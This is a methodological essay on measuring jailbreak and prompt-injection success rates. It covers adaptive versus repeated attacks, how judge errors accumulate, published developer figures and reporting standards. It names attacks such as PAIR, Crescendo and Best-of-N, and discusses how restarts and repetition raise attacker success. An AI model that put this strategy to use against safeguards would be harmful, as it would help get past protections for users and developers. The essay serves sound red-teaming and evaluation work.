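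Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models and varied what the attacker could see. According to the abstract, attacks needed about a thousand queries when only the answer was visible, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible. The results section reports a smaller reduction, about tenfold, for showing both the probabilities and the reasoning. The theory predicts a slope of −1 between the information per answer and the number of queries on logarithmic scales. The average slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for a non-adaptive attack that kept paraphrasing the request.

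The non-adaptive slopes partly reflect the experiment's design. Paraphrasing ignores the token probabilities, so revealing them raises the measured information without changing the number of queries. The adaptive attacks also used different methods from the start, so the gap between the two groups can't isolate the effect of feedback. Comparing the same adaptive methods with more and less information visible gives better evidence of that effect.

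### What makes adaptation help or hurt

Informative feedback has the most direct support, from that last comparison. A bare refusal may reveal little about why a query failed, while token probabilities can show that one failed query came closer than another. Kaneko and Baldwin tested this by varying the information in the feedback, but they didn't include a repetition arm that started from the same first query. In the Google test, the attacker learned whether the monitor or the model had stopped it but still didn't beat repetition.

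An adaptive method may also need several turns of exploration before it overtakes repetition. Suppose each of its first three attempts has a 5% chance of success and each later one has a 40% chance, while a fresh query always has a 15% chance. After three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39% with repetition and 14% with the adaptive method. The two are almost level after four, and after five the adaptive method leads by 69% to 56%. None of the experiments described here has shown such a crossover. Kramár and colleagues found none within ten turns, and *BrowseSafe++* has no repetition arm with which to test for one. With the detector in place, extending the search from 16 attempts to 64 raised the success rate against Flash-Lite from 70% to 84%, but more attempts would help repetition too.

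A capable attacker should make better use of each failure, but there is little evidence for this. When Google improved the attacker's instructions, the first turn succeeded more often, which helps both adaptation and repetition, and repetition stayed ahead. The strong models in *BrowseSafe++* may explain its high success rates, but the main experiment didn't compare them with weaker ones. A direct test would run both strategies with several attacker models and check whether the gap between them changes.

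Adaptation can hurt when the attacker keeps revising a failed approach. Suppose a fresh query succeeds 20% of the time, but a revision of a failed one succeeds only 5% of the time. Ten fresh queries succeed at least once in 89% of runs, compared with 50% for one fresh query and nine revisions. Starting over with a fresh query after five attempts raises the 50% to 58%. After each failure, the attacker should revise only if the next revision is more likely to succeed than a fresh query, or if the attacker will learn enough from it to improve later attempts.

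Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed their search to avoid fixation by periodically setting aside recent revisions and returning to the original injection and the best candidates so far. They don't report a version without this step. Fixation, uninformative feedback or a weak attacker could each explain why repetition outperformed adaptation at Google. A third arm that adapts but restarts every few attempts, with the same total number of queries, would help separate these explanations. If restarts closed most of the gap to repetition, fixation would be the likely cause.

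## Judge errors that accumulate over attempts

The calculations so far have mostly treated the judge's labels as correct. But a judge that rarely errs on a single answer can err often over a whole run, because one wrong approval is enough to count the goal as reached. The false positive rate, f, is the share of unsuccessful answers that the judge labels as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval among k unsuccessful answers is

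1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If the judge wrongly marks a fraction f = 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, a goal that the model never fulfils counts as reached 4.9% of the time after five attempts, 9.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Even if the errors aren't independent, the chance after k attempts can't exceed k × f, so this judge adds at most five percentage points at five attempts.

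Judges also miss real successes. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and detects 80% of successes. The tester uses it on the earlier example, where 20 of 100 goals have a 50% chance of success per attempt and the other 80 have no chance.

| Attempts per goal | True any-success rate | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 22.4% |
| 20 | 20% | 34.6% |
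| 100 | 20% | 70.7% |

With one attempt, missed successes outweigh false approvals, so the success rate measured with the judge is slightly too low. Misses matter less over more attempts, because an achievable goal usually succeeds several times and the judge has to detect only one of those successes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a test. Misses still matter for hard goals at small budgets. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, missing a fifth of the successes lowers the rate at five attempts from 9.6% to 7.7%. Misses also matter at any budget if the judge misses every success of some kind, such as those in a language it can't read.

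A late approval is less likely to be genuine than an early one. If each run in the example stops at its first approval, about 90% of the approvals on the first attempt are genuine, compared with 56% on the fifth and 9% on the tenth. By the tenth attempt, nearly all the possible goals have been achieved and have left the sample, while the impossible ones keep producing false approvals at the same rate. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in code, where the tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder and more prone to false approvals. When they penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

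### Errors that cluster

Judge errors usually cluster on certain goals, which slows their accumulation. Suppose a judge never errs on 90% of the impossible goals but wrongly approves 10% of the answers on the rest, so its average false positive rate is 1%. The share of impossible goals with at least one false approval is then 4.1% after five attempts and 10% after 100. If the errors were independent, those shares would be 4.9% and 63%. In the extreme case, where the model repeats one answer for each goal and the judge always gives it the same label, the share stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts.

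Asking again may not expose clustered errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each approved by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can even make approvals less trustworthy. Suppose that a judge approves each correct answer 90% of the time, approves one wrong answer in ten 80% of the time, and never approves the other wrong answers. Taking the majority of three calls raises the approval rate for correct answers from 90% to 97%, a factor of 1.08. For wrong answers it rises from 8% to 9%, a factor of 1.12, so a larger share of all approvals is wrong. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the share of genuine approvals that a system approaches after many attempts if and only if the factor is larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics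 problems but not on a set of science questions.

Safety judges share mistakes too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave to harmful requests under five attack methods. On several requests, the automatic judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on answers that all the other judges had mislabelled.

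The title's comparison with a coin flip applies only to a selected set of answers. The team labelled only answers that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already counted as successes, and then balanced the harmful and harmless ones. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to label, so accuracy over all answers would be much higher. It also means the study can't show how many successes StrongREJECT missed. The study does show that a second automatic judge adds little protection on the answers where a tester most needs it.

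### Searching for the judge's approval

An adaptive strategy that revises its queries until the judge approves is searching for the judge's mistakes as well as the model's, so the judge's false positive rate may rise during the run. If the rate is 1% on the first attempt and 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% on the next four, the chance of at least one false approval is 23%, compared with 4.9% at a constant 1%. Testing the judge only on first attempts wouldn't reveal the increase.

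Repeated attempts can also exploit a judge's mistakes even when the attack doesn't learn from earlier attempts. Schwinn and colleagues tested Best-of-N, an attack that randomly alters the text of a request, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the automatic judge, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by its precision, the share of judged successes that human labellers confirmed.

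The counts in the paper imply that labellers found harm in 1,437 of the 6,642 approved answers, or 22%. The paper reports 78% beside that count, but it also reports that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose, which fits the lower figure. The labellers looked for willingness to comply and did not require working instructions, so a stricter definition of success would lower the figure further.

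Multiplying by the judge's precision works for a test that counts one approved answer per goal. A goal with several approved answers is more likely to include a real success, which is why Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several instead of stopping at the first. If each approval had an independent 22% chance of being correct, five approvals would include at least one real success 71% of the time. But every approval for an impossible goal is false, so the tester has to check the approvals as well as count them.

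Evidence that adaptive attacks exploit the judge is weaker. One attack in the study used a judge's scores to guide its search. Among the answers this attack drew from Llama-3.1-8B, an automatic judge called JailJudge ranked harmful answers above harmless ones 48% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 64% for a version of the attack without judge feedback. The search may have found answers the judge couldn't assess, but this result covers only one judge and one model. Human harm ratings stayed roughly level as the searches progressed, but they cover only approved answers, so they don't show whether later attempts succeeded more often.

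### Stopping on a false approval

Besides affecting pooled rates, stopping at the first approval limits what anyone can check afterwards. Suppose the fourth answer would have been a real success, but the judge wrongly approves the second, so the run stops there. If another judge later correctly rejects the second answer, the goal is recorded as a failure even though the full run would have reached it.

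If a goal has chance p per attempt and the judge approves an answer with chance s, real or not, the chance that a stopped run ends in a genuine success is

(r / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ),

where r is the chance that an answer both succeeds and gets approval. Iyengar derives this for systems that submit one approved answer. With p at 20%, a false positive rate of 10% and no misses, r is 20% and s is 28%. After five attempts, the first judge reports 81%. A perfect second judge confirms 58%, but the true any-success rate is 67%. With more attempts the true rate approaches 100%, while the confirmed rate can never exceed 71%.

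The tester can avoid this loss by using the full budget on every goal and having the second judge label all the answers. If that costs too much, the second judge can check each approval as it occurs, and the run can continue after a rejection. In an adaptive test, the tester should decide beforehand whether to tell the attacker about a rejection, because that information may change every later query.

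### One hundred answers to each request

The repeated-request experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how far judges can diverge over many attempts. With 100 answers to each of the 50 unmodified requests, sampled from Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8, the any-success rate depended heavily on the judge:

| How the team defined or judged success | Requests with at least one success |
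|---|---|
| Answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model using StrongREJECT's scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal manual check | about 42% |

Even a low rate of answers without a refusal phrase could produce the 100% result. If only 5% of the answers to each request lacked one, the chance of finding at least one such answer among 100 would be 99.4%.

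Even the 50% result could come from a low rate of judge errors. If the judge wrongly approved 0.7% of unsuccessful answers, independently, it would report a success for half of the requests even when there were none. A check on individual answers could easily miss an error rate that low. The manual check is therefore the best evidence that many of the successes were real, and it largely confirmed the language-model judge's approvals. It relied on one author's subjective criteria, though, so the 42% is only a rough estimate.

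The experiment's stated settings include a fixed random seed of zero, which could have produced 100 copies of the same answer. That evidently didn't happen, because no request passed the refusal-phrase check with a single answer, but all of them passed with 100.

Both judges could be correct by their own definitions despite the gap between 100% and 50%, because one checks whether the model refused and the other checks for a specific and convincing answer. Two judges with the same definition could also disagree because one approves failed attempts or the other misses successes. Equal rates would prove little, since the judges might approve different answers.

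Reading the answers can show which judge is right. In the team's main benchmark, the translation attacks succeeded in 96% of cases according to the refusal-phrase check and 2.7% according to the language-model judge. The team read 50 of the final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. If success means useful help with the request, the refusal-phrase check was wrong about those 31. The classifier was more lenient than the language-model judge on some attacks and stricter on others. It approved far more of the translation attacks, but it approved none of the 150 cases for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while the language-model judge approved 56.

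### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

An any-success rate describes whether a persistent opponent can obtain the forbidden result at all. One success may be enough if the opponent wants dangerous instructions. The rate does not show whether a successful query will work again, which matters if the opponent wants to share the query or build it into an automated service, or if a developer has to reproduce the failure before fixing it.

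For a query with chance p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ, which can be far below the chance of at least one success:

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 59% |

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Consistency for Attack Success, which requires a harmful verdict on all k evaluations. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models, with two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. Raising the requirement from one harmful verdict to ten in a row lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they compared. For PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The abstract gives a drop of up to 30 points, more than these results show.

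These drops reflect the judge's behavior more than the attacks'. When the team set the judge's temperature to zero, the rate was the same for one verdict and for ten. If the tested model had written a new answer for each verdict, at the temperature of 0.5 used in the main comparison, some answers should still have changed from harmful to harmless. The ten verdicts therefore appear to be repeated labels of one answer. They measure how consistently the judge labels that answer, not how often the model would give a harmful answer again.

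The judge's temperature had a larger effect than the number of verdicts. For the Crescendo attack, the rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with the judge at temperature zero and 32% at temperature one. Neither figure is necessarily closer to the truth. A judge at temperature zero can make the same mistake every time. But a judge that approves a truly harmful answer 90% of the time will approve it ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

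The team also applied the stricter rule while searching for queries, this time sending each candidate to the model repeatedly with different random seeds. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one raised the share of candidates that later passed the ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 percentage points. Testers can therefore search for dependable queries, but each candidate takes more attempts.

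The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The paper mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, with five separate attack runs for each, but the confidence intervals in its appendix are based on 5,000 results. If a rate of 80% came from 50 results, its margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, and wider after allowing for correlation between runs on the same prompt.

### Checking a judge and its claimed successes

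To validate a judge for an any-success rate, the tester should have people label every answer in a sample of whole runs. Let T be the share of runs with a real success in which the judge approves at least one answer, and F the share of runs without one in which it does so. If A is the true any-success rate, the judge will on average report

R = T × A + F × (1 − A).

Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for single attempts. Solving it for A gives

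A = (R − F) / (T − F).

Suppose the judge reports 30%, and the labelled runs give a T of 90% and an F of 12%. The corrected rate is then 23%. But if F comes from six false approvals in 50 runs, its 95% interval runs from about 4.5% to 24%, which gives corrected rates from 30% down to 9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) constructs confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the test.

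The labelled runs should come from the same model, attack and budget as the test. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge's labels give a success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of errors on each. Nguyen and colleagues recommend labelling both a representative sample of answers and the cases where judges disagree, and recording whether the labellers knew which attack or model they were assessing.

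The next step is to check each claimed success with a judge that had no part in the search, preferably a person. Using a different model may not be enough. When Chouldechova and colleagues chose the best answer with a separate scoring model instead of the final judge, the any-success rate fell only modestly. But the scoring model was trained with the same method as the judge, on data from the same source, so the two probably shared many errors.

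The tester should then send each confirmed query again, perhaps ten times, in fresh sessions with new random seeds. If the query depended on an earlier conversation, each rerun has to restore that conversation first. The share of reruns that succeed estimates how often the query works, which is more informative than a pass or fail. A query that fails every rerun may still have succeeded the first time, so the tester should keep the original success in the any-success rate if a reliable judge has confirmed it.

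Suppose the judge approves an answer for 30 of 100 goals and a person confirms 24 of them. The tester should report the unconfirmed rate of 30%, the confirmed rate of 24%, and the rerun results. Checking only approvals can't reveal missed successes, so the tester should also read some of the 70 runs without an approval. With five attempts per goal, reading 20 of these runs means reading 100 answers. Finding one missed success among the 20 would suggest about 3.5 among all 70 and raise the estimate to 27.5%. However, a sample that small is compatible with anywhere from almost no missed successes to about 17 among the 70.

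## Reporting and comparing any-success rates

Huang and colleagues compared repeated sampling, which had a success rate of 89% against a version of Llama 2, with GCG, which had a rate of 31%. However, they allowed 392 answers per request for repeated sampling and only one for GCG. If every answer to every request had the same 0.56% chance of success, 392 answers would be enough to produce a rate of 89%.

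GCG might have had the higher success rate if each attack had been given only one answer. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled the same model, about 20% of single answers succeeded under most settings, compared with 31% for GCG. This is only a hint, because the two experiments may differ in other ways, but we can't tell from the two published rates which attack was better.

### When two rates can be compared

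Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because the two rates measure survival over different periods. They propose two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each published rate be a sound estimate of its own estimand.

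Two rates should differ only in the thing being compared. A tester who compares two models should use the same success criterion, the same kind of goals, the same attack with the same resources, and the same rule for turning several attempts into one result per goal, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the aggregation.

Comparisons between kinds of harm often violate the condition on goals. A paper may report that a model is more vulnerable to requests about adult content than about crime, using a separate list of requests for each. If the adult-content requests are milder, the gap may come from the lists rather than the model. The comparison would make sense if both lists were representative samples of what real users ask.

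Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack for which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as the judge gave 64% and 36%. Even an identical procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained a new version of a model on the test requests, its results won't mean the same thing as the old version's.

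The aggregation is the easiest part to overlook, because papers use the name "attack success rate" for all of these quantities:

| Aggregation | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of goals on which a single answer succeeds |
| Top 1 of K answers | Share of goals on which at least one of K answers to the same query succeeds |
| Top 1 of several attacks | Share of goals on which at least one of several different queries succeeds |
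| Top 1 of several settings | Share of goals on which the model gives a forbidden answer under at least one decoding setting |
| Best 1, new goals | Success rate of the single best attack on goals that played no part in building it |
| Best 1, same goals | Success rate of the single best attack on the goals used to build and choose it |

A "top" rate, which allows a different attack for each goal, can be much higher than a "best" rate, which is the rate of the best single attack. Suppose five attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 goals, with no overlap. The best single attack has a rate of 20%, but the top-1 rate is 100% because every goal has an attack that succeeds on it. Published labels don't reliably distinguish the two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found one well-known paper that uses "Top-1" for the first and another that uses it for the second.

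They also found that many papers define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. Converting one kind of rate into another requires a record of every attempt, which readers usually don't have, so Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments.

### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much a ranking can depend on the budget and the structure of the search. They tested two attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, using the same 50 harmful requests and the same language-model judge. DeepInception sends one prepared query for each request, while Rewriting adaptively revises its query based on earlier results.

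| Test | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32%, with one answer | 64%, with five separate searches of up to five answers each |
| Revised | 66%, with five answers to the same query | 16%, with one search of up to five answers |

Rewriting led by 32 percentage points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. We can't tell from the revised test how much of this 82-point swing came from the budget, though the test looks fairer because each attack gets at most five answers.

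For DeepInception, the team changed only the number of answers, and repetition is enough to explain the improvement. If one answer succeeds on 32% of requests, at least one of five independent answers can succeed on up to 85%. For rewriting, the team cut the answers from 25 to five and the separate searches from five to one. A search that begins with an unpromising query may never find a successful one, so running five searches gives an attacker an advantage beyond the extra answers.

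Losing four fresh starts could account for most of the drop. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches can succeed on at most 58%, which is close to the original 64%. The 16% comes from eight requests out of 50, so its 95% interval is 7% to 29%, and the maximum for five searches could be from 31% to 82%. But each fresh start also added up to five more answers, so this calculation doesn't separate the effect of fewer starts from the effect of fewer answers either.

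A different design could separate the effect of how the answers are arranged from the effect of how many there are. Comparing one search of five answers with five searches of one answer each would test the arrangement at a fixed budget. Keeping five searches and varying their length would test the number of answers with the number of fresh starts held constant. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tests only the combined change. They also ran each version only once.

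### What developers publish

Developers' reports vary just as much. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and found that organisations use different attempt budgets, judges and threat models. They avoided comparing numbers across papers when a difference in protocol changed the estimand.

The clearest recent figures for several attempt budgets concern prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released a similar card for Claude Opus 5 in July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its comparison with other developers' models.

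| Model and test | One attempt | Larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | | 57.1% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
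| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta), same benchmark | | 16.5% at 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), same benchmark | | 20.0% at 15 |

Anthropic says its coding, computer-use and browser tests use adaptive attackers. For the Gray Swan benchmarks, the phrase "within 15 attempts" gives the maximum number of attempts but not the strategy. It could describe results from an attacker who learns from each failure or from a tester who works through 15 stored attacks.

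The Opus 4.5 figures show why calculating unpublished rates from the single-attempt rate is unreliable. With a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the independence formula gives 38% at ten attempts, not far from the published 33.6%. At 100 attempts it gives 99%, but the published rate is 63%. The formula overestimates because some goals were evidently much harder than others, as in other tests.

Only figures from the same benchmark support a ranking. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 at both one attempt and 15, so choosing between those budgets doesn't affect their order. Comparing tests from different system cards is riskier. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding. For the newer Opus 4.8, it reports that an adaptive attacker built with a Gray Swan tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards on. The newer model may be more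 vulnerable, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the higher rate.

Readers can sometimes infer how small a test was from its reported percentages. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the 200-attempt rates were 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which match 11/14 and 8/14. The test may therefore have had only 14 scenarios, and the safeguards may have changed the outcome in three of them. With 14 scenarios, the 95% interval for the rate without safeguards would run from 49% to 95%. The single-attempt rate of 17.8% isn't a multiple of 1/14, so it must be an average over many attempts per scenario.

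A rate of zero also needs a sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of a wider set, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% at the budget the testers used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

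Other published rates are shares of attempts, even where the attacker had many attempts per goal. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment but calculated the success rate as a percentage of attacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives the result as 1%. If the attacker used all 100 attempts every time, 1% could mean that every attack succeeded in 1% of environments, or that one attack succeeded in each environment. If the attacker stopped at its first success, an exact 1% would mean that it succeeded in at least half the environments, because each environment where it failed would add 100 failures and each one where it succeeded would add only one success.

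OpenAI has published both kinds of rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, two other versions of the model. Sol was the most vulnerable of the three on these figures, but the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models in the benchmark that Anthropic used. The tests used different attacks and counted success differently, and either difference could explain the reversal.

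For an earlier model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI counted scenarios instead of attempts. GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. This gap reflects a difference in skill only if both made a similar number of attempts, and a program can easily make far more than a person.

The same test can produce very different success rates depending on the unit counted. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a public competition in which testers attacked 50 AI agents, and reports both a 100% success rate and one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The 4% is a share of chats, so the 100% must be a share of some larger unit, such as agents, each of which faced many chats.

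Conley and Chang (2026), in a report for the technology company Cisco, tested 15 commercial models with single queries and with multi-turn attacks, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report the complement of the any-success rate, which is the share of scenarios that resisted k adaptive attempts. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that share was 87% at 150 attempts and 66% at the full budget of 320.

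### What a sound report contains

A sound report gives enough information for another tester to repeat the test and for a reader to work out the estimand. It begins with how many goals there are, where they came from, how the tester chose them and how much each one counts. For example, if an attack succeeds on 10% of 90 fraud goals and 50% of 10 weapons goals, the rate is 14% when every goal counts equally and 30% when each category does.

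The report should then describe the strategy. For a fixed strategy, it should give the list of queries or the source of repeated draws. For an adaptive strategy, it should give the first query, the information the attacker receives after each failure, and the number of separate searches. The reversal that Nguyen and colleagues found shows why the report should include the number of searches as well as the total number of attempts.

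The report should state the budget's unit, because an attempt could be one query, one conversation or one plan with several conversations. It should also state that the tester set the budget before testing began, and whether failed calls and retries count towards it. If a procedure generates nine answers but passes only three to the judge, the report should give both numbers. The stopping rule should define when each run ends and when the whole test ends.

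Resets determine what one attempt can carry over to the next. The report should state whether each query opens a new chat, whether the tested system keeps memories or files, and whether the attacker keeps a memory of earlier goals. It should also list the decoding settings (temperature, random seeds and any limit on answer length), the exact model version, the hidden instructions and the state of any safeguards. The state of the safeguards changed the rate for Opus 4.6 by about 20 points.

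Readers need the definition of success, the judge's version and instructions, the score that counts as a success, and the results of validating the judge on whole runs. Researchers should also disclose whether the attacker used the same judge to guide its search. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model both to help run two of the attacks and to score the results, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the scores.

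The results should include the rate at every budget from 1 to k and the number of first successes at each attempt. Intervals should treat the goal, not the attempt, as the unit of observation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so even an ordinary interval would improve on common practice. Claiming that an attack learns from failures also requires a repetition baseline with the same budget.

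Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring the resources a strategy uses by separately counting queries to the tested model, calls that write new queries and calls to the judge, and by accounting for the length of the answers. They also recommend saving every query and answer in order. Their own study falls short of their recommendations because it has no saved attempt histories, no repeated runs of the whole procedure and no formal human labelling.

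### One number or a curve

A single headline number has advantages over a curve. A buyer choosing among 15 models can compare 15 percentages at a glance but will struggle to compare 15 curves. A company can write a number into a release policy or track it across versions.

The main reason to report the full curve is that two models' curves can cross. Suppose model A always fails on 20 of 100 goals and never on the other 80, while model B has an independent 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal. At one attempt, the any-success rate is 20% for A and 5% for B. At five attempts it is still 20% for A but 23% for B, and at ten it is 40% for B. B therefore ranks as safer if only the one-attempt rate is reported, but the ranking reverses at ten attempts. The curves for the attacks that Feng and colleagues tested crossed in the same way.

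Attackers also differ in how many attempts they can make. Someone who hides instructions in an email may get one chance before the recipient's agent moves on, while someone with a private copy of an open-weight model can try thousands of times, so no single k describes both. Nguyen and colleagues add that a curve distinguishes a model with a low risk per attempt from one that holds up under repeated attempts, and that a single combined score hides what produced it.

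A tester who has labelled every attempt already has the data for the curve, so publishing it requires only extra space. The summary can therefore give a single number, but the report should still include the full curve. The headline number should always appear with its budget and strategy, as in "30% within five adaptive attempts".

Comparing developers would still require a shared budget of attempts. The tests in the table above report rates at 10, 15, 100 and 200 attempts, and most of them share only the single-attempt rate. The rate can't fall as k grows, which allows some comparisons between different budgets. If one model has a rate of 30% at ten attempts and another has 20% at 15 on the same test, the second would have had at most 20% at ten and so did better, apart from sampling error. If the second had 40% at 15, the order at ten attempts would be unknown.

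### A model report for 100 goals

The following invented report uses the same pattern of first successes as the opening example, with 30 of 100 goals reached within five attempts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | An adaptive attacker with up to five attempts obtained a confirmed forbidden answer for 30 of 100 goals (30%, 95% interval 21% to 40%) |
| Goals | 100 requests drawn at random from a list of 1,200 about fraud, all with equal weight |
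| Strategy | The first query is the request in its original wording; an attacker model writes each later query after reading all earlier answers in the run |
| Budget and stopping | Five queries per goal, set before testing; a run ends at the first confirmed success or after the fifth answer; the test ends after 100 goals |
| Resets | One run per goal; every query opens a new chat; the attacker model keeps no memory of other goals |
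| Settings | Temperature 0.8, a new random seed for each query, standard hidden instructions, safeguards on |
| Judge | A language model labelled every answer; a person checked each approval immediately and rejected seven of 37; a run continued after a rejection |
| Missed successes | A person read all 100 answers from 20 of the 70 unsuccessful runs and found no success |
| Baseline | Five fresh copies of the first query, judged the same way, reached 18 goals; the difference is 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20) |
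| Cost of the adaptive runs | 425 queries to the tested model, 325 calls to the attacker model, 425 calls to the judge, 137 answers read by a person |

The report would then give the curve:

| Attempts allowed | New goals reached | Any-success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 2 | 7 | 17% | 10% to 26% |
| 3 | 5 | 22% | 14% to 31% |
| 4 | 4 | 26% | 18% to 36% |
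| 5 | 4 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

The intervals come from the exact method for a proportion, with each goal as one observation. All five rows describe the same 100 goals, and 20 of those goals had their first success after the first attempt, so the curve rises even though the intervals overlap heavily.

The baseline comparison also uses the fact that both arms share their goals. Suppose 14 goals succeeded in both arms, 16 only with adaptation and four only with repetition. The difference is (16 − 4)/100, or 12 points, and its standard error depends on the 20 goals where the arms disagreed:

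√(16 + 4 − 12²/100) / 100 = 4.3 points.

The entry on missed successes shows how much the 30% relies on the judge. Finding no missed successes in 20 of the 70 unsuccessful runs is compatible with up to eight among the 70, so the true count for these goals could be as high as 38. Reducing that uncertainty requires reading more of the failed runs rather than making more attempts.

### How to spot pooled attempts in a poor report

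Suppose another tester makes all five attempts at each of 100 goals, even after a success, and 60 of the 500 attempts succeed. The tester publishes an attack success rate of 12%, with n = 500 and a 95% interval from 9.2% to 14.8%, and states that an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. The report doesn't mention a stopping rule.

The sample size is the plainest sign of pooling, because 500 is the number of goals multiplied by the number of attempts. If the report omitted n, a reader could recover it from the interval. For a rate p with a margin of m either way, an ordinary 95% interval implies a sample of about

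p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)².

With p = 0.12 and m = 0.028, this gives 517, which is close enough to 500, given rounding. If the report describes only 100 goals, the interval must have been calculated as if attempts were independent. The correct margin is between 2.8 points, if attempts at the same goal are unrelated, and 6.4 points, if all five always have the same outcome. It is 4.7 points in the opening example, which has the same totals.

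Decimals can also show that a reported rate pools attempts across goals. If each of 100 goals has one run, the any-success rate must be a whole percentage, so 12.4% can't be an any-success rate, but it could be 62 successes in 500 attempts.

The claim about 20 attempts is an extrapolation, since nobody made more than five attempts at any goal. It comes from putting the pooled success rate of 12% into the independence formula, which gives 1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%.

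From the pooled rate alone, the report's readers can tell only that the any-success rate at five is between 12%, if all five attempts succeeded on each of 12 goals, and 60%, if every success was on a different goal.

The missing stopping rule matters because it can help a reader recover the any-success rate from a poor report. Suppose the report had instead given a rate of 7.1% from 425 attempts at 100 goals, with a budget of five attempts per goal. The total is below 500, which suggests that some runs stopped early. If each run stopped at its first success, every success belongs to a different goal. Multiplying 425 by 7.1% gives about 30 successes, so the any-success rate is 30%. This calculation doesn't work if some runs stopped for another reason, such as a crash.

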